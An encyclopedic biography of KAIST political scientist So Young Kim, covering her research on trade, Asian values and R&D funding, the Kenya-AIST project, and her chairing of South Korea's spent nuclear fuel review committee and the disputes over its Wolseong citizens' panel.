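# So Young Kim, science and technology policy scholar at KAIST

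## How did So Young Kim come to KAIST, and what has she done there?

So Young Kim (김소영) is a South Korean political scientist who works on science and technology policy, which covers what research a government pays for, how it judges the results, and what rules it sets for new technologies. She is a professor at KAIST, a research university in Daejeon whose full name is the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, and belongs to its graduate school for science and technology policy. She also heads the university's International Office, which handles its relations abroad. Her best-documented public role was chairing a national review of spent nuclear fuel policy in 2020 and 2021.

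The most recent record of Kim's International Office post is a list of KAIST appointments published on 27 July 2026 (박 (2026), in *[인사] KAIST*), which gives her title as 국제협력처장, literally head of the office for international cooperation. Her profile on KAIST's international site, *So Young Kim*, calls her "Vice President of International Office", which sounds more senior. The Korean list puts three vice presidents of the university at the top, followed by college deans and then office and department heads, including Kim. The list does not separate new appointments from renewals, so the year she took over the office is uncertain.

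### Education and first posts

Kim earned her first degree, in English education, from Seoul National University in 1993. She took a master's in political science there in 1996, then went to Northwestern University in the US as a Fulbright scholar. She received an MS from Northwestern in 1999 and a PhD in political science in 2004. The dates come from *So Young KIM*, her member's entry at the Korean Academy of Science and Technology (KAST), and the subjects from Moon's July 2020 news report, *New Chairperson of the Spent Nuclear Fuel Review Committee Appointed*.

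Moon describes Kim's MS as a degree in social science methodology. *So Young Kim*, a biography on the website of the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation, gives the subject as "mathematical methods in social sciences" and lists international political economy as her other speciality at Northwestern. Either way, she left with formal training in statistics and politics, which she has used since.

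Her dissertation was about globalization and the welfare state, not science policy. Northwestern University's *PhD Placements* gives its title as *A mistaken link, divergent paths: Globalization, economic insecurity and social spending (1950–1999)*, and its chair as Michael Wallerstein, a political scientist who worked on trade unions and inequality. It addressed the old puzzle of why countries that trade a lot tend to have governments that spend a lot, when one might expect global competition to force taxes and benefits down. The standard explanation, the compensation hypothesis, is that trade exposes a country to swings in world markets, which make incomes and jobs less secure. Insecure workers then want protection, and governments provide it through social spending.

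Kim disputed the early part of that chain. If openness does not make an economy more volatile or its workers more insecure, then insecurity cannot be what connects trade to spending, however strongly the two are correlated. The "mistaken link" is this supposed connection through insecurity. The "divergent paths" are probably those of rich and poor countries, judging by an article on the same question two years later. In *Globalization and Perceptions of Economic Insecurity*, Kim (2006) found that more trade went with greater fear of job loss outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and with less fear inside it.

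She worked as a data archivist at the University of Chicago's Social Science Computing Center from January to July 2004. In August she became an assistant professor of political science at Florida Atlantic University, where she stayed until December 2006. KAST dates her arrival at KAIST to February 2007.

### KAIST and its policy school

The South Korean government set up KAIST in 1971, under a special law, as the country's first graduate school of science and engineering, according to Min (2017), in *The role of the International Office of KAIST*. According to KAIST's own timeline, it separated from the research institute KIST in June 1989; merged with another institute, KIT, and moved to Daejeon the following month; and merged with the Information and Communications University in 2009.

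A political scientist is an unusual hire for an engineering university, but one fits in KAIST's Graduate School of Science and Technology Policy. The school takes students from science, engineering, medicine, law, the humanities and the social sciences. Master's students take basic courses in public policy, political science, economics, cultural studies and history, and have two years to write a thesis. Doctoral students have up to four years for a dissertation. KAIST expects graduates to work in universities, government, international organisations, NGOs, companies and journalism. The school's stated purpose is more political than one might expect at an engineering university. KAIST's *Mission Statement* refers to policy knowledge for "a diverse, democratic and just society".

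Kim is responsible for two of the fourteen fields in the school's doctoral examinations, public policy and quantitative analysis in public policy. The fields are divided among seven professors, and her colleagues cover subjects such as the history of science, the philosophy of science policy, ageing and technology, and macroeconomics. Each candidate must pass in three fields, with one retake allowed in each, after settling the scope with the professor responsible. Quantitative analysis is close to what Kim studied for her MS at Northwestern, and it is the clearest link between her earlier study of welfare states and her work in science policy.

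She has also headed the school, though her exact dates are unclear. KAST lists her as assistant professor, associate professor and department head in a single entry starting in February 2007, without dating each step, and Northwestern University lists her as a full professor. KAIST's *The Introduction of Graduate School of Science & Technology Policy* (2014), an invitation to an information session on 7 April of that year, names the director as Buhm Soon Park, the colleague who examines in the history of science. In July 2020, Moon wrote that Kim had already served as head. Her term was most likely between those two dates, although a term before Park's can't be ruled out entirely. Neither KAIST nor KAST links any particular reform to her term.

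Kim was away from Daejeon from February to June 2012, as a visiting professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta.

### The Kenyan institute

Kim's largest documented project for the university lies outside Korea. It is the founding of a graduate university in Kenya on the KAIST pattern, the Kenya Advanced Institute of Science and Technology or Kenya-AIST. (Kenyan officials and newspapers often shorten this to "KAIST" as well, so a headline about KAIST's charter or its first students may have nothing to do with Daejeon.)

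KAIST itself was founded with foreign help. According to Times Higher Education's *KAIST passes on founding favour by establishing Kenyan university*, it began with $6 million from the US Agency for International Development and a blueprint by Frederick Terman, a former Stanford provost and one of the fathers of Silicon Valley. South Korea is funding the Kenyan university through a government-to-government loan from Korea Eximbank, the state bank that finances the country's exports and handles its development loans. In February 2019, CCE Online News' *Korea plans tech school at Kenya's Konza Technopolis* put the South Korean commitment at 9.4 billion Kenyan shillings, roughly $94 million at the time. The project team included two South Korean firms, Samoo Architects and Engineering and Sunjin Engineering and Architecture.

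According to GESDA, Kim carried out a feasibility study, paid for by Korea Eximbank, for the Kenyan institute. KAST then lists her as coordinator of the project itself from January 2019, and KAIST uses the title "project manager". None of these sources describes her day-to-day work, so it is hard to tell how much of the institute's design is hers and how much belongs to the architects, the bank and the Kenyan ministries.

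The work has gone slowly. In early 2019 the institute was due to be operating within three years. In 2022 Kenya took the legal step of establishing it under Legal Notice No. 130 as a constituent college of Dedan Kimathi University, according to Education News' *Kenya-AIST gets charter, 110 fully sponsored students to begin master’s programmes* (2026). Marita (2025), in *[PHOTOS] Construction of Kenya-AIST at Konza Technopolis complete*, reported in March 2025 that construction had finished and that the Kenyan cabinet had recently approved the institute's establishment. The site is Konza Technopolis, a technology city that the Kenyan government is building in Machakos County as a flagship project of its Vision 2030 development plan.

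The institute gained full university status on 14 May 2026, when President William Ruto granted its charter at a ceremony in Nairobi, covered in People Daily's *Ruto awards university charters to KAIST and KEMRI* (2026). The charter allows the institute to run its own affairs. It still had no students, but Mulwa (2026), in *History as the first-ever postgraduate only university opens in Konza City*, reported that the first group would arrive "in coming months" and called it the first university in Kenya to teach only postgraduates.

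At a campus celebration attended by a vice president of Korea Eximbank, Emmanuel Mutisya, the chair of the institute's council, said he expected admissions to begin in the first quarter of Kenya's next financial year (July to September 2026), according to Kangero in *KAIST University to start admissions following recent charter award*. He expected the institute to admit 110 master's students and 24 doctoral students, all on full scholarships. The first programmes are to be in ICT engineering, including AI, robotics and cybersecurity, and in agricultural biotechnology. Marita's list of fields a year earlier also included mechanical and electrical engineering, so the institute seems to be opening with a narrower range than planned.

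Kenyan officials have high hopes for the institute, though its first class has only 134 students. In ITWeb Africa's *Kenya launches AIST for transformation*, the Kenyan envoy Thigo calls it "a strategic national asset". Mutisya describes a more modest plan to start with a small number of outstanding students and expand gradually. Whether the KAIST model works in Kenya will depend on the students and professors the institute can recruit, and it was still looking for both in May 2026.

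### Other university posts, awards and the academy

Alongside the International Office, Kim has headed KAIST's Office of Global Initiative, whose aims are similar to those of the Kenyan project. KAIST created the office in 2019, the same year she began work as project coordinator. Her undated welcome note, *Message from the Head of the Office of Global Initiative*, gives the office three jobs: developing campuses abroad, setting up research projects with foreign partners, and teaching entrepreneurship internationally. She wants KAIST to become a "world bridge institute" that shares its experience with developing and developed countries. She does not mention Kenya in the note, but the project there is the obvious example, because KAIST itself began with foreign aid and is now helping to found another university.

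At KAIST, she has been president of the Women's Faculty Council and vice-president of the Faculty Council. She has also directed the Smart Research and Education Center and the Korea Policy Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is the Korean policy label for economic change driven by AI, data and automation. From February 2020 to February 2021, she chaired the committee that produced the university's fiftieth-anniversary history. The Kenyan project was under way during that time, and in July 2020 she also took over the nuclear fuel review.

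Judging by their names, at least three of her awards also recognise service or collaboration rather than research. KAIST gave her its Excellence in University Service Award in 2010 and its Excellence in International Collaboration Award in 2018. In 2019 she received an award for service in science and technology from the National Assembly's committee on science, ICT, broadcasting and communication, and in 2024 she received the science minister's award for national strategic technology.

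The Korean Academy of Science and Technology (KAST) has elected Kim a member, but does not give the year. It lists her fields as R&D policy, the science and technology workforce, and the governance of emerging technologies. The list does not include international political economy, the subject of her doctorate.

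## What has she studied, and what did she find?

Kim first studied trade and welfare spending, and later how governments fund science and what scientists believe about their work. Each of her main articles uses statistics to test a claim that people have mostly argued about in general terms, drawing on data from many countries or a large survey.

### Does trade make an economy less stable?

Kim turned part of her doctoral work into an article for *International Organization*, a leading international relations journal. The article came out on 25 January 2007, just before she started at KAIST.

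In *Openness, External Risk, and Volatility*, Kim (2007) tested part of the compensation hypothesis, the idea that governments spend more in open economies because trade makes people's incomes less secure. She examined whether trade leads to economic swings, a step that people take for granted when they compare only trade and spending. She distinguished openness from external risk. Openness is how much a country trades, and economists usually measure it as exports plus imports as a share of national income. External risk is how hard shocks from abroad can hit the country, and they usually measure it by how much its export prices move relative to its import prices. A country that sells mostly copper may be as open as one that sells a hundred kinds of manufactured goods, but a slump in one world market will do far more damage to the copper exporter.

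Using data on 175 countries from 1950 to 2002, Kim found that greater external risk consistently went with greater volatility in major economic totals such as national output. Openness to trade by itself mostly had no statistically significant effect on that volatility.

That leaves the correlation between trade and government spending without its usual explanation. Kim concluded only that volatility "may be a mistaken link" and called for more research on what does connect the two. One candidate is country size. Small countries have to trade more because they make fewer things at home, and they may also need larger governments relative to their economies because some of a state's costs do not shrink with its population.

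Down (2007), in *Trade Openness, Country Size and Economic Volatility*, also concluded that size matters: the size and depth of markets may have driven volatility in developed economies in the second half of the twentieth century. Trade may even have made these economies steadier, because a firm that can sell in many countries suffers less when demand falls in one of them, and a small economy that joins a large market shares in its stability. This goes further than Kim, who found that openness had little effect in either direction.

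Later evidence from individual industries is less favourable to Kim. Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2009) found that industries more open to trade were more volatile but less tied to the ups and downs of the rest of the economy, which partly offsets the effect on the volatility of the whole economy. On balance, they still found that more trade went with more volatility.

The step that Kim questioned remains in dispute. Her test is also limited because it uses national totals. A country's output can stay steady while one industry collapses and another booms, and workers in the collapsing industry will still want help. Kim's 2006 study of people's fear of losing their jobs is closer to what voters experience, and it linked trade to more fear in countries outside the OECD. The compensation hypothesis could still hold despite her 2007 result if it is based on the risks to particular workers rather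 than the volatility of the whole economy.

### Do Asian values exist?

After she moved to KAIST, Kim tested another popular claim: that Western-style democracy suits Asian societies badly because they put family, community and order ahead of the individual. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, and other politicians argued this in the 1990s. Kim Dae-jung, who later became president of South Korea, disputed it in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in 1994. Both sides argued mostly from history and philosophy.

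Kim (2010), in *Do Asian Values Exist?*, asked whether Asians differ from other people in the attitudes that the politicians described, and whether someone who holds one of those attitudes tends to hold the others. She sorted the claims into four groups: attachment to family, attachment to community, attitudes to authority, and the work ethic. She then used multilevel models to separate differences between individuals from differences between their countries, and factor analysis to see whether answers to different questions tend to rise and fall together.

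The results partly contradicted the stereotype. East Asians held stronger work values than people in other regions, but they were less committed to family values and leaned less towards authority. Among South and Southeast Asians, a preference for strong leaders and a belief in parental duty each formed a distinct set of attitudes. The four groups of values did not form a clear whole among East Asians.

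This is a problem for the politicians' argument, because they often attributed Asian values to Confucianism, which has its deepest roots in East Asia. But survey answers are a rough guide to culture. People who take duties to their parents for granted may not stress them to an interviewer, and a question about strong leaders can mean different things in a democracy and in a one-party state.

Researchers are still working on how to measure these values. Huang (2024), in *Confucian Culture and Democratic Values*, argues that earlier studies missed the complexity of Confucianism and the possible influence of political systems. Huang also uses four dimensions, including authoritarianism and family values, so researchers still divide the idea into parts but haven't settled on which parts to use.

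### What happens to research budgets in a recession?

In a 2014 article in *Science and Public Policy*, Kim applied her interest in economic insecurity to science funding. A recession can lead a government to either cut or increase research spending. People and politicians think less about the distant future when times are hard, and research takes a long time to produce results, so it is easy to cut. But governments also spend more in recessions to support the people and industries at risk, and research can benefit from that.

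In *Government R&D funding in economic downturns* (2014), Kim asked whether such funding depends on the kind of capitalism a country has. She drew on varieties of capitalism, a theory that divides rich countries into two main types. In liberal market economies, such as the US and Britain, firms raise money on stock markets and hire and fire fairly freely. In coordinated market economies, such as Germany, firms depend more on long-term relationships with banks, unions and one another.

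The theory's central idea is that a country's institutions reinforce each other. A German firm whose bank doesn't demand quick returns can keep its skilled workers through a slump, which makes training them worthwhile. If the same habits shape government, one would expect coordinated economies to protect long-term spending such as research when short-term pressure is greatest.

Kim tested this on 21 OECD countries from 1981 to 2011, and the results largely supported the theory. In coordinated economies, government research funding was distinctly countercyclical, meaning it tended to rise in bad times. *Public R&D Investment in Economic Crises* (2021), a later paper on the same subject, reports that she found no clear relation between research funding and the economic cycle in liberal economies, or in mixed ones that fit neither type well.

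The 2021 paper describes Kim's study as an exception in a small literature, but gives its period as 1981 to 2008, leaving out the last three years stated in Kim's own abstract. Those years take in most of the Great Recession, when many governments brought in emergency spending. If the data include them, her result may partly reflect that spending; otherwise, it rests on milder recessions. The same paper reports Makkonen's comparison of European research budgets in 2010 with those of 2006 to 2008, in which roughly half of the 27 EU countries responded countercyclically. The countries clearly differed in their responses, but the comparison does not show that their type of capitalism was the reason.

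Kim's result is good evidence that research budgets vary with a country's type, but her design can't fully show that type is the cause. With 21 countries, there are only a few of each type, and countries of the same type share many other things, such as their tax systems and traditions of public research. Countries also rarely change type, so there is little chance to see whether their research budgets change when they do.

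### Which scientists believe in sharing?

Kim's next study looks at the people who receive the money. In the 1940s the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought guided science:

- Communalism: findings belong to everyone.
- Universalism: a claim's truth does not depend on who makes it.
- Disinterestedness: scientists work for knowledge and not for personal gain.
- Organised scepticism: scientists test every claim before they accept it.

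Critics called this a storybook picture that helped scientists resist outside control. But few researchers had asked working scientists whether they believed in the norms. In *The Ethos of Science and Its Correlates* (2018), So Young Kim and Yoonhoo Kim surveyed 633 scientists in South Korea. They considered the country a useful place to ask because most of its researchers had trained in the US, and the scandal over results fabricated by the stem-cell scientist Hwang Woo-suk, once a national hero, had made many of them think hard about ethics.

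Kim and her co-author looked for links between scientists' support for each norm and their age, sex, other personal characteristics, training and working life. Communalism stood out because support for it depended strongly on working conditions: the size of a scientist's research funding, their professional network and their involvement in affairs outside academia. Kim and her co-author took this as confirmation of a growing worry that commercial pressure threatens the common ownership of research.

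An earlier survey, *Norms and Values of Korean Scientific Community* (2008), found that 684 scientists at 16 universities and 7 government-supported institutes tended to reject both communalism and disinterestedness. They accepted universalism, gave lukewarm support to organised scepticism, and saw secrecy and intellectual property as legitimate. The 2018 study adds an account of which scientists hold the norm of communalism. Because it surveyed them at only one time, it can't distinguish whether outside work changes scientists' beliefs or scientists who care less about sharing choose more outside work.

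The link to funding matters for policy because a government that wants open science may have to look at how it pays researchers, which an ethics course would not change.

### Studies for government and books in Korean

Kim has also done commissioned research, including two large domestic projects named by GESDA. *Identification of Strategic Research Areas in Basic Research*, for the National Research Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic science, was about which areas of basic research deserve priority, a hard problem because the value of such research is difficult to predict. *Measuring Social Impacts of the Public R&D Programs*, for the Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning, was about what society gets from the research it has paid for. GESDA does not give the findings of either project or say whether the government acted on them. Kim later wrote about a related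 problem in *To boost South Korea's basic science, look to values, not just budgets* (2022), which criticised the rigid and time-bound way South Korea assesses research.

Her edited volume, *Science and Technology Policy: Theories and Issues*, seems from its title to be a survey of the field for students and practitioners more than a case for one position. Such a survey is harder to write in South Korea than it would be in an older discipline. In *Discussion of the Paradigm of Studies on Science and Technology Policy*, Yi Chan-Goo, Oh HyounJeong and Kim EunMi checked whether 19 Korean books on the subject defined the field and its scope. They tentatively concluded that, as of 2017, the field did not yet have a shared paradigm. They proposed defining it by two aims, advancing science and technology and using them to solve public problems. So Young Kim's two commissioned studies fit this definition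 fairly well, the first under advancing science and the second under using it for the public.

Kim wrote *Ten Science Questions for the President* (대통령을 위한 열 가지 과학 질문) for politicians and voters, with Sungeun Kim, Miryang Kang, Doohyun Sung and Seulgi Lee. KAIST published the book in 2021 and lists it among the publications of the policy school's students. Her co-authors' other work differs greatly from her own statistical articles. Kang has studied how disabled people and engineers develop walking robots together, Sung works on the philosophy of science, and Lee has written about pesticide poisoning in the 1970s.

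The questions came out of small online discussions among KAIST professors and students, according to Kim Bong-su's *KAIST to Verify Science and Technology Policies of Major Presidential Candidates* (2022). They fall under three headings: urgency, "inclusion and equality", and "socio-technical imagination", which roughly means the kind of society people hope to build with technology. The headings suggest a broader view of science policy than the usual concern with budgets and economic growth.

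KAIST planned to present the questions on 18 January 2022, at the start of a three-day event with candidates and campaign officials before that year's presidential election. Chihyung Jeon, then head of the policy school, said he hoped the next president would show "a bold and rational philosophy" about science and Korean society. Presenting the book's argument as questions suited that purpose, because a candidate from any party could answer them.

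### From welfare states to science

Kim kept working on political economy after she joined an engineering university in 2007. Her 2010 article on Asian values is unrelated to science policy. Her 2014 article most clearly connects her two subjects. It takes the idea that economic insecurity changes what people want from government from the debate over the compensation hypothesis, and applies it to spending on research instead of welfare. By 2018 she was studying scientists themselves.

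KAIST adds basic science, big science and aid for science in poorer countries to the fields that the Korean Academy of Science and Technology lists for her. Both list the governance of emerging technologies, which includes AI, but neither KAIST nor GESDA names a scholarly article or book by her on AI, and KAIST names no publications from 2024 to 2026. Her published research is strongest on public spending and on attitudes, and she has taken part in debates about AI mainly through committees, advisory work and public comment.

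## What did she do as chair of the spent nuclear fuel review?

Kim became chair of the Spent Nuclear Fuel Management Policy Review Committee in July 2020 and presented its recommendations in March 2021. The South Korean government had set up the committee in May 2019 to consult the public on whether to build more storage for used reactor fuel at the Wolseong nuclear plant in Gyeongju, in the south-east, and on what to do with all of the country's used fuel in the long run. The Wolseong question was more urgent because the plant was running out of space.

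### The storage problem at Wolseong

Fuel stays hot and highly radioactive after it leaves a reactor. Plants first cool it in pools of water and can later move it to dry stores, where metal or concrete containers block the radiation. Wolseong had two kinds of dry store, canisters and a newer type called MACSTOR. Moon reported in *Increased Possibility of Delay in Wolsong MACSTOR Expansion Discussions* that the canisters were full and the MACSTOR units were 95.4% full in June 2020. The committee expected the last space to run out by March 2022. Reactors 2, 3 and 4, which supplied 21.9% of the electricity in Daegu and North Gyeongsang Province, would then have to stop. New units take 19 months to build, so work had to start by August 2020.

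In April 2016, the plant's operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), had applied to build seven more MACSTOR units. The nuclear regulator approved them only in January 2020.

Opponents thought the reactors should close early instead. They made their case in *당면한 ‘고준위 핵폐기물 공론화’* (2019), a set of papers from a debate held by 고준위 핵폐기물 전국회의, a coalition of civic groups. The three reactors were due to retire between 2027 and 2029, so the expansion would allow six to eight more years of operation. The new stores had a design life of 50 years, and the fuel could be in Gyeongju until the 2070s if the country found nowhere else for it. Opponents also objected on legal grounds. When Gyeongju agreed in 2005 to take the country's less dangerous nuclear waste, a special law restricted building spent fuel facilities there. The government got round this by classing the MACSTOR as part of the power plant.

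### How Kim became chair

By June 2020, anti-nuclear groups were refusing to take part in the committee's review, and conflict among residents had led to the cancellation of three public briefings in Yangnam, the township next to the plant. At a meeting on 24 June, six of the nine members present wanted to continue anyway. The chair, Jeong Jeong-hwa, and two others voted against.

Jeong resigned on 26 June, calling a consultation without the anti-nuclear side "a tilted playing field". Jeong mostly blamed the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy for failing to dispel the suspicion that it only wanted to rush the expansion through, as Moon reported in *Jeong Jeonghwa, Chair of the Used Nuclear Fuel Review Committee, Resigns*. Jeong wanted a new committee that included the interested parties and answered to the president or prime minister. The ministry replied that the law put the committee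 under its own minister. It also said the anti-nuclear groups contradicted themselves by stressing the importance of consultation, refusing to take part, and then complaining that the process was unfair.

Jeong asked who among the remaining members "would dare to become chairman". They elected Kim on 1 July, at a meeting that all ten attended, according to Moon. The Korean Academy of Science and Technology dates her chairmanship from May 2019, which can't be right, because Jeong was still chair in June 2020. Kim probably joined the committee as an ordinary member in May 2019, since in August 2020 she spoke of the work "we" had been doing over the past year.

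The Wolseong consultation was already under way when she took over. Its organisers had drawn the names of the citizens' panel on 22 June and held the first session on 27 June. As chair, Kim was therefore responsible for most of the panel's study period, its final meeting and the use of its results, but not for choosing its members.

### The citizens' panel

Unlike respondents to an opinion poll, members of a citizens' panel study the subject before they give a final answer. The organisers started with a pool of 3,000 Gyeongju residents, 2,000 from the three towns nearest the plant and 1,000 from the rest of the city. They narrowed this to 722 people, 460 of them from the three towns, and drew the panel by lot. This gave extra weight to people living near the plant, some of whom depend on it for work.

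The final panel had 145 members. They studied online for three weeks, using materials and lectures from the committee, and met for a forum on 18 and 19 July. The organisers surveyed them three times. The results below come from Moon's *Wolseong Nuclear Plant Avoids Shutdown... Reexamination Committee "81.4% Support Expansion"*.

| | 27 June (first session) | 18 July (start of forum) | 19 July (end of forum) |
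|---|---|---|---|
| Support for expansion | 58.6% | 80% | 81.4% |
| Correct answers about nuclear fuel | 60.7% | 77.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct answers about temporary storage | 45.5% | 86.9% | 86.9% |

At the end, 118 members supported the expansion, 16 opposed it and 11 were unsure. The gain in support came from members who had started out unsure. Of the 48 who were unsure in June, 35 supported the expansion by the end. If all 145 members answered the first survey, about 85 supported the expansion at the start and 12 opposed it, so support rose by a net 33 and opposition by four.

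Almost all the change also came before the forum. The online study added about 31 supporters, and the two days of discussion added about two more. This makes the study materials very important. The rising scores are good evidence that members learned the facts, but people can also learn facts from a one-sided course. Jeong had warned in June that the organisers couldn't find a balanced set of speakers for the forum.

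The committee's best evidence of broad agreement was that support reached at least 65% in every group it checked, by place of residence, age, sex, occupation, education and income. Some of those groups must have been very small in a panel of 145. Of the panel members, 91% said they were satisfied with the process. In Moon's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"*, one resident compared the three weeks to online school and expected most people to accept the result.

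Kim told reporters on 20 July that the committee would pass minority opinions on to the government in full if the panel split evenly. The panel did not split evenly, and the government approved the expansion on 20 August.

### Was the panel fair?

Opponents rejected the result even before the committee announced it on 24 July. Kim answered them at a public briefing on 26 August, which Moon covered in *Review Committee*. She conceded that the process was "not perfect" but said there had been no distortion or unfairness, and that a separate verification committee would have caught any. The committee then put its survey and other materials on its website. The Justice Party, a small left-wing party, had complained in July that the government was withholding basic data.

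The day before the briefing, one of the party's lawmakers, Ryu Ho-jeong, produced a list and said that 21 of the 145 panellists were interested parties, such as employees of KHNP's partner companies or suppliers. The committee's spokesperson, Lee Yun-seok, replied that the organisers had excluded KHNP employees, their families and other connected people from the original pool of 3,000. If any had slipped through, he said, the other panellists would have noticed during the discussions.

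This is only a partial answer, because Lee did not address the 21 names one by one, and a panellist could easily fail to notice that another worked for a supplier. But even if Ryu was right about all 21, and all of them voted for the expansion, removing them would leave 97 supporters out of 124, or 78%, so their votes alone could not have produced the majority. This calculation can't settle the other accusation about recruitment, that the organisers kept opponents out, because nobody knows how any people left out would have voted.

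The exclusion of Ulsan, a large city close to the plant, is harder to defend. About 90 of its civic groups, unions and political parties demanded that the government annul the result. Kim gave two reasons for leaving its residents out. A preparatory group had decided, before the committee existed, to consult people in the Wolseong area. And when the committee wrote to Ulsan groups in the spring of 2020 to discuss cooperation, they boycotted the whole process. She accepted that Ulsan's residents had a stake and said talks on how to hear them were continuing.

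Her first reason does not fit the account that 고준위 핵폐기물 전국회의 published in 2019. The preparatory group, which met for six months in 2018, had 15 members from government, the plant towns, environmental groups and the nuclear industry. It never agreed on the area to consult: the three industry members wanted a radius of 5 km around each plant, while the eight local and environmental members wanted to include the emergency planning zone, which extends 20 to 30 km. The account comes from Lee Sang-hong, an environmental campaigner who was in the group, so it is partisan, but he quotes the options in detail. Moon's *Review Committee to Decide on Wolseong MACSTOR Expansion by Next Week*, a report on Kim's own July briefing, also describes the choice between 5 km and 30 km as unsettled and left to the government.

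Consulting Ulsan might not have changed the decision. Under the eight members' proposal, if the two areas disagreed, the committee would have respected the host city's view as far as possible, and Gyeongju's panel was strongly in favour. The proposal would still have given Ulsan's residents a formal hearing.

The preparatory group had agreed to hold the national debate before the Wolseong consultation, because residents can't properly judge a "temporary" store until they know when and where the fuel will go next. The committee did not keep to that order. The Wolseong panel gave its answer on 19 July 2020, two weeks before the national panel finished. Kim said in July that the two were separate agendas. The committee rushed because of the deadline, but Wolseong's residents had to decide without knowing how long the fuel would stay.

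On 6 October 2020, residents opposed to the expansion filed a criminal complaint with prosecutors in Seoul. Park reports in *Wolseong Nuclear Power Plant 'MACSTOR Expansion Consultative Group' Launched* that they accused officials of the ministry, the committee and the local organising body of manipulating the survey. The outcome of the complaint is unclear, and no court ruling or official audit on the panel is known.

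Later research helps explain why the dispute matters. In *Do Procedural Fairness and Conflict Perception Affect the Acceptance*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2024) used survey data from people living near South Korean nuclear plants. Those who thought the procedure was fair had more trust, and trust affected whether they accepted temporary storage. In *Determinants of Public Acceptance by Spent Nuclear Fuel Management Strategy*, Baek and Han (2026) interviewed local leaders for and against nuclear power in four plant areas, including Wolseong. They concluded that early disclosure and real participation matter more than compensation. Neither study evaluates Kim's panel or settles the dispute, but they suggest that a fast decision can make it harder for the government to gain another community's trust later.

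### The national panel and the 2021 recommendations

The second consultation, on long-term policy, used a larger panel. The organisers chose 549 people from a pool of 20,009 across the country to match the population by region, sex and age. The first discussion meeting was due in June but was delayed because the committee had been unable to assemble a group of experts. It took place under Kim by video from 10 to 12 July, with the panel split into 52 small groups.

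Kim announced the results on 30 October 2020, nearly three months after the final survey. In that survey, 63.6% of the panel chose centralised interim storage and disposal, up from 38.9% in an earlier round, as Moon reported in *Review Committee Concludes on "Centralized Interim Storage and Disposal"*. Under this plan, fuel would go from the power plants to one central store and later into a permanent underground repository on the same site. The panel also showed 91.9% support for a new body to manage the policy, and 80.1% wanted scientists to assess a site before a majority of local residents gave their consent.

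The committee's final recommendations followed on 18 March 2021, and Joo, in *Review Committee Recommends Establishing a Special Act and Independent Administrative Committee*, describes four main ones:

- A special act to define the terms, set the procedure for choosing a site and provide support for the host region.
- An independent administrative commission to run the whole policy.
- Reversible decisions, so that a later government could go back a stage in the project, and retrievable waste, so that people could take the fuel out again if technology improved.
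- Interim storage and permanent disposal on one site as the first choice, with separate sites still open for consideration.

Several of these ideas predated the committee. The government's 2016 plan had already put both facilities on one site, and the 2018 preparatory group had raised reversibility. The call for an independent commission was closer to a change of position, because it partly addressed Jeong's objection to the industry ministry being in charge. Kim had already said in July 2020 that the problem needed a political decision above the ministry. The main recommendations did not include Jeong's other demand, that anti-nuclear groups and other interested parties sit on the deciding body.

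Kim noted that many of the proposals needed legislation and asked the government and the National Assembly to work on them together.

### What happened next

The government adopted its second basic plan for high-level waste on 27 December 2021. It promised a special act and a dedicated organisation, and required a local referendum before any final choice of site, according to Kwon's *Mandatory Resident Voting for Spent Nuclear Fuel Site Selection*. The government aimed to open an interim store within 20 years of starting the search for a site, and a permanent repository within 37. In the meantime, power plants could keep spent fuel on their own sites after consulting nearby residents.

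The National Assembly did not pass the act until February 2025, and it came into force on 26 September. It covers much of what Kim's committee had asked for, including a siting procedure, support for the host region and a new commission. This overlap is not enough to credit her with the law, because the government had sent an earlier siting bill to the Assembly in 2016 and the parties negotiated the final version long after her committee reported. In The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Hyunkwon Kim, First Chairman of the High-level Radioactive Waste Committee* (2026), the new commission's first chair, former lawmaker Kim Hyun-kwon, attributes the act to the experience of nine failed attempts since 1983 to find a site.

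The commission has nine members and comes under the prime minister's office, so the industry ministry no longer runs the policy. The government chose the narrower approach to defining the area to consult about new storage facilities at power plants. The rules cover cities, counties and districts with land within 5 km of the facility, according to Asia Economy's *High-Level Radioactive Waste Management Committee Established... Accelerating Repository Site Selection*. This area is much closer to what the industry's members wanted in 2018 than to the emergency zone.

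The commission held eight meetings between February and September 2026 and appointed 35 outside experts, according to 뉴스토마토's *고준위 방폐물 부지선정 기준 마련…관리 기본계획 연내 수립* (2026). On 30 October it settled the criteria for ruling out sites. They exclude areas with active faults or a record of earthquakes above magnitude 5.5, as well as Gyeongju, because it already has the repository for less dangerous waste, 이데일리 reported in *활성단층·규모 5.5 초과 지진 지역엔 고준위 방폐장 못 짓는다* (2026). The spent fuel at Wolseong will therefore have to leave the city eventually.

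In November 2026 the commission published a draft of the third basic plan, for 2027 to 2056. The plan is to invite local governments to apply in the first half of 2027 and choose a site by 2038, as 세계일보 explained in *고준위 방폐물 포화… 부지선정 이번엔 끝내야* (2026). The interim storage facility would open by 2050 and the repository by 2060. Kim Hyun-kwon wants local governments to be able to withdraw after applying, which is a more limited form of the reversibility recommended in 2021.

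박 (2026) reports in *9차례 무산 방폐장 부지 공모 ‘플랜B’ 없다* that there is no separate plan for delays. The new dry stores at power plants are big enough only if the fuel starts to leave in 2050, so a long delay could force the plants to expand them again. That would bring back the question the Wolseong panel faced in 2020.

The argument over whom to consult has also returned. The commission gave the public 20 days to comment on the draft, from 4 to 23 November, and held three briefings, in Daegu, Busan and Gwangju, all on weekday afternoons. 강 (2026), who attended the Busan briefing, points out in a critical column, *핵발전 공론화 허상… "10만 년 오염 책임, 의견수렴 고작 20일"*, that Daegu and Gwangju have no nuclear plants and that Ulsan, which is near two plants, again had no briefing. The commission told the Busan audience that it could add more briefings if needed.

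## What part has she played in science and AI policy?

Kim's clearest work on AI is a public guide to its use in healthcare, published in August 2021 while she directed a policy centre at KAIST. Most of her other advisory work has been about research funding, scientists' careers and new technology in general. KAIST, GESDA and the science academy KAST list many government posts for her, but none specifically on AI.

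### The Fourth Industrial Revolution centre

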